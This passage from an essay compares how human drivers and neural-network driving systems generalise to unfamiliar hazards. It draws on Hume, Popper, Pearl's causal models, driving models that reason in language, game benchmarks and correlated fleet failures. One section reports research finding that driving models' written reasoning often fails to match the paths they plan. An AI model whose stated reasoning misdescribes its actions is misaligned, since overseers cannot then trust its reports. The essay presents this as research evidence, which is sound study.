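The distortions also cover only one kind of novelty, familiar objects shown in unfamiliar pixels. Driving through confetti resembles these tests, but many road hazards are unfamiliar objects or arrangements in a clear image, such as a flooded lane or a rolling roadblock. A system could do very well at recognising a dog under a layer of stickers and still fail to respond correctly to a police officer who has stepped behind a van.

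To stop in time, a driver has to know where the low-loader ends, so choosing the right category may not be the skill that matters. Shown a clear photograph of the vehicle, a person and a network would probably both answer "truck" and score full marks.

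## Whether the limits of human and machine drivers differ in kind

People and networks both fail in unfamiliar conditions, though often on different things. The claim that their limits differ in kind could mean several things. One kind of driver might have a justification for its predictions about unseen cases that the other lacks. The two might use different processes to get from familiar cases to new ones, and so fail in different cases. Or a passenger or regulator might need different evidence to trust each one.

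These claims are independent of each other. Two schoolchildren may both get a sum right, one by working it out and the other by remembering the answer. A teacher who wants to predict how they will do on the next sum needs to know which child worked it out.

### The same logical position

Hume's argument applies to anything that learns from a finite number of cases. Every driver, human or machine, needs an inductive bias to generalise from the vehicles it has met to the low-loader. Hume's question about what justifies that bias is the same whether the bias comes from inheritance, earlier lessons or a network's architecture.

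A network's finite experience is therefore a poor reason to prefer a human driver, whose experience is also finite. But this argument leaves nearly every practical question open. One weather forecaster may be right far more often than another, even if neither can solve Hume's problem of induction.

Followers of Karl Popper would object that people do not rely on induction. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) presents his view as a solution to Hume's problem. In this view, scientists guess at explanations and try to refute them. It is rational to prefer a theory that has survived to one that has not, even though survival doesn't make the theory certain or even probable. If people conjecture while networks only generalise from data, Hume's problem might seem to affect only the networks.

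This does not help the driver behind the low-loader. The theory that solid objects stop cars has survived many past tests, but the driver has to rely on what it predicts for the next few seconds. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection to Popper. A theory's past survival gives nobody a reason to act on its predictions unless past survival is a guide to future success, which is the inference Hume questioned.

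Popper's account doesn't clearly separate people from networks either. Nielson and Elton argue that training is itself a process of variation and selection, because the program repeatedly replaces its parameters with better ones while engineers try different training settings. The comparison is loose, because a training program calculates how to change the parameters, but their definition allows any method of producing variants. People and networks seem to be in the same logical position whether Hume or Popper is right.

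### Explanations and causal models

People and networks more plausibly differ in how they generalise. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts pattern recognition, which finds features that predict a label or a reward, with model-building, which works out what causes what and uses the result to explain, imagine and plan. Lake and colleagues argue that people start building models early, because infants already expect objects to be solid and other people to have goals. These expectations still hold when a task is new, so people can learn it from few examples.

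The Waymo car that moved off after passing traffic hid a police officer shows why this could matter. A driver who understands that the officer wants traffic to stop will keep waiting when a van hides him, while a network that has learned only to stop when a raised hand is visible will start moving again.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causes, distinguishes three levels of question. Association concerns what one observation implies about another, intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that no amount of passively observed data can, on its own, answer questions about intervention.

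Suppose one trip in ten is in fog, and 90 per cent of drivers go slowly in fog but only 10 per cent do in clear weather. The table gives crashes per 10,000 trips.

| | Slow trips | Fast trips |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 | 2 |
| Fog | 10 | 20 |
| All recorded trips | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| If everyone drove at this speed | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Driving slowly halves the risk in both kinds of weather. Yet slow trips in the recordings end in a crash about two and a half times as often as fast ones, because half of them take place in fog. A system that learned only which speeds go with crashes would treat slowing down as dangerous. The last row comes from Pearl's formula for the effect of an action:

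*P*(crash | do(slow)) = sum over both kinds of weather of *P*(crash | slow, weather) × *P*(weather).

The formula weights fog by how common it is, not by how often people drove slowly in it. It gives the right answer here only if weather is the sole common cause of speed and crashes. The recordings can't show that, so it has to come from knowledge of how driving works. Pearl concludes that a machine needs a causal model to cope with a changed environment, because associations don't show which mechanisms have changed.

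The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Habaraduwa (2024) applies this idea to machine learning in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*. A Greek myth attributes the seasons to the goddess Demeter and her daughter's marriage, but a storyteller could substitute another god and explain the seasons equally well. General relativity allows no such substitutions, and it implied that black holes exist before anyone had observed one. Solid objects do not pass through one another, and making an exception for turbine blades would contradict the rest of mechanics. The rule "brake for rear ends with number plates" is easy to vary, because many altered versions would fit the million stopped vehicles just as well.

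A good explanation can also replace a great deal of data. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed the asteroid Ceres 22 times before losing it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out where it would reappear by using Kepler's laws, which describe an orbit with just six numbers that he could estimate from Piazzi's observations. Habaraduwa uses the case to distinguish Gauss's prediction from Kepler's explanation. The case also shows that an explanation can serve as an inductive bias, because Kepler's laws ruled out most of the curves that fitted the observations.

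Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, warns against expertise that comes only from sampling, in a book extract published by Nautilus. He imagines a trillion numbers with an average of 100,000. Nearly all of them are small, but 1,000 are as large as 100 trillion. A billion random draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing all 1,000. In his example none of them appears, so the sample average seems to have settled at about 10,000. People can learn about rare events in other ways, such as reading about them or working out that they are possible.

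Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues that driving systems make statistical guesses and lack judgement when the world doesn't match their training data. One of her examples, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), closely resembles the low-loader. In March 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data. A person who had never seen an articulated bus could normally still see where it ended.

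Human driving is less thoughtful than these arguments can make it sound. Drivers don't work through a theory of mechanics in the half second before braking, and Lake and colleagues themselves describe people as combining causal models with fast responses that do not use one. Drivers sometimes pull out in front of a motorcycle even though they know that motorcycles are solid. Explanations help most when there is time to think, for example at a flooded road, and least in an emergency. They can also be wrong. Newton's theory of gravity was very hard to vary, but its prediction for Mercury's orbit was slightly off.

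### Learning causes from data

A network may still be able to learn causal models. Pearl's limit applies to passive observation, and he notes that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things and AI planners can learn them by acting. A driving network that practises in a simulator is also acting, although the causal relations it learns are those of the simulator, which may differ from those on the road.

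*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent whose results stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This supports Pearl's view that robustness requires a causal model, but it also implies that a network that is robust to enough kinds of change has such a model, even if nobody built one in. The theorem does not help engineers certify a car, because they would first have to show that the car is robust.

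Lake and colleagues accepted in 2016 that future networks might acquire intuitive physics, causal reasoning and similar abilities. One disputed ability is systematic compositionality, which means understanding new combinations of familiar parts, such as a stop sign in a construction worker's hand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack it. Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a network could generalise as systematically as people after training on a stream of tasks that required combining known parts in new ways.

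Woydt and Wüst (2025) reply in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the training set-up. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) find that networks match people in compositionality and inductive biases when researchers judge both by the same standards. But they point out that these networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems. Traffic recordings are not such data, so a network that learns only from driving may not develop the same abilities.

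### Driving models that reason in language

Some newer driving models, built on networks already trained on text and pictures, write a short explanation of the scene and then produce a path for the car. The chip company NVIDIA describes one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). NVIDIA trained it partly on 700,000 video clips with explanations that link what is visible to a driving decision, and compared it with a version trained to predict only the path.

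The model with explanations left the drivable area in 11 per cent of 75 difficult simulated scenes, and the other version did so in 17 per cent. It came too close to other road users in 3 per cent of the scenes instead of 4 per cent, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 km. The other road users in the simulator replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car. The model with explanations probably stayed on the road better, but these results provide little evidence that it was safer around other people.

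Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found in *AnchorReasoning* that explanations helped models in unusual driving scenes. They trained eight models on explanations that referred to particular objects in the image, and the models became better at predicting the path a car should take.

It is doubtful that such models closely follow their written reasoning when they drive. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested models on recorded scenes such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's, with at most 4 for a safe path that ignored the navigation instruction. The table also shows the scores after they removed the reasoning, and how often a path matched every action the reasoning described.

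| Model | Reasons before acting | Average score | Score without reasoning | Path matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |

Three of the four reasoning models beat all the models without reasoning, so they seem to generalise better to rare scenes. But removing the reasoning made almost no difference, so the reasoning they produce while driving can't explain much of their advantage. When Wagner and colleagues made the two Alpamayo models produce nonsensical reasoning, most of the planned paths remained sensible. The advantage may come from what the models learned in training, or from larger networks and more data.

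The researchers tested six more reasoning models, including general-purpose ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across all ten models, the path failed to match at least one described action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes. A simple program that carried out each model's written actions produced better paths than the model itself for all but the two Alpamayo models, which had the best scores. These scores are only a rough guide to real driving, because the test did not simulate how other road users would react.

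People also give reasons that did not guide their actions. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none gave its position as a reason. A mismatch between stated reasons and actions therefore doesn't distinguish machines from people. It does mean that engineers cannot assume a car will stop for a turbine blade just because it correctly describes one as an obstacle.

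### Unfamiliar games

Games provide stronger evidence that a network can work out how something unfamiliar behaves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what their moves do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. About 500 members of the public played them to provide a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. With this harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it devised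 during the game.

The model discovered rules by acting and used them to plan, which is hard to dismiss as pattern matching. Its standard score falls short of what people can do, but it did much better when it could keep its reasoning, so the shortfall may be due more to memory than to an inability to find the rules.

The result gives much less reason to trust a network with a car. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. The games also wait for the player to move, whereas a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres every second while its driver decides what to do. A player can find out what a block does by walking into it, which would not be a safe way for a driver to learn about turbine blades. Players also know from the start that a game is unfamiliar, while a driver may mistake a strange vehicle for an ordinary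 one.

Driving also demands much greater reliability. If a fleet met 10,000 strange scenes a year and handled 99.9 per cent of them correctly, it would still fail ten times a year. Astra's two scores show how much a result can depend on the software around a network, so a score in a game cannot replace a test of the complete car.

### Eyes and a brain

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has argued that since people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and a neural network should be enough for a car. He is right that human drivers prove a system can drive at a human level while relying mainly on vision, so images must at least sometimes contain enough information.

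But this doesn't show that a particular trained network can drive that well. Musk's argument supports only the assumption that a good rule for driving from images exists, much like the assumption of a perfect rule in the simplest PAC bound. To learn whether training has found such a rule, engineers have to study the network itself. Human drivers also have inherited tendencies and years of experience that a network trained on driving videos may lack.

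Human drivers also show only that vision is enough to drive as well as a human. Lidar could help a car do better than people where human vision is weak, for example in judging how fast it is approaching a stopped vehicle. But extra sensors do not guarantee better driving, since the Cruise car had cameras, radar and lidar when it hit the bus. Waymo's safety record does not show whether Tesla's cars can be safe without lidar, because Waymo's cars use it.

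### What a driving test relies on

No regulator would approve a robotaxi on the evidence from a British practical driving test, which takes about 40 minutes. If a learner drives 15 miles without a serious mistake, the zero-failure bound shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they make such mistakes at most once every five miles on average.

The examiner can rely on much more than those 15 miles. Habaraduwa notes that the test covers practical skills and leaves the rest to a degree of faith that the driver will do the right thing. This faith has an inductive basis, because hundreds of millions of people with similar eyes, brains and childhoods have already learned to drive, and insurers know roughly how often new drivers crash. The examiner treats the learner as another member of that population, so the test mainly has to identify people who lack the skills that driving requires.

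The driving test works because people's abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can follow road signs and merge with traffic can almost certainly also tell that a turbine blade is solid, so the examiner does not need to check. A network's abilities need not go together in these ways. It might merge perfectly and still fail to detect a chain across the road, as early Waymo software sometimes did. The same test result is therefore much weaker evidence about a network than about a person.

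Part of this difference is temporary, since a fleet can build up its own record. An average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, or about 800,000 in 60 years, which is too few to measure one person's risk of a fatal crash, so outsiders rely on the figures for people in general. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are much better evidence of how its cars perform on average than a licence is of how its holder does. In the case of the turbine blade, though, the examiner can still draw on long familiarity with human minds, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a network. A software update can also change a fleet overnight, whereas learner drivers change little from one year to the next.

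### The same software in every car

Human drivers differ from one another, while the cars in a fleet usually run the same software. Suppose a strange scene occurs 10,000 times, and each human driver has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. There will be about 100 failures, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose a fleet's software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes it fail in this scene every time. The expected number of failures is still 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000.

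Real drivers fall between these extremes. People share some weaknesses, and a car's response can vary with the light or the angle of approach. But cars in a fleet share connections and software updates, so many can fail at once. Cummings describes a driver whose car got stuck among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost contact with their remote-operations centre. The update that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses caused the same error in several cities within weeks. Human drivers in Austin and Atlanta would be very unlikely to all start making the same new mistake in the same month.

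The same copying lets every car in a fleet benefit when one car meets a rare hazard and engineers repair the fault. An average American driver would have to drive for more than 7,000 years to expect to meet a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles. People pass on some lessons through driving instruction, laws and road design, but much more slowly, and not everyone follows them.

Identical software also makes some tests more informative. If a car fails to detect a staged turbine blade, engineers have good reason to think the rest of the fleet would fail too. They would learn little about other human drivers from one person's failure in the same test.

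The strongest remaining difference between human and machine drivers is probably that identical copies of a machine driver can fail together. Networks may learn to use causes and explanations much as people do, and fleets can accumulate long records, but neither would prevent this. However, the difference concerns how errors spread across many drivers and has little to do with how any one of them generalises. A fleet that ran entirely on hand-written software would have the same problem.

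The difference matters more to a city than to a passenger. In the example, a passenger who meets the strange scene faces a 1 per cent risk with either kind of driver. A city has more reason to worry about the fleet, because the city's emergency services could cope with 100 crashes spread over a year but not with thousands in one week. Companies can reduce the risk of many crashes at once by releasing updates in stages. They could also keep two differently built versions on the road, but the versions might still share faults, and repairs would take longer to reach every car.
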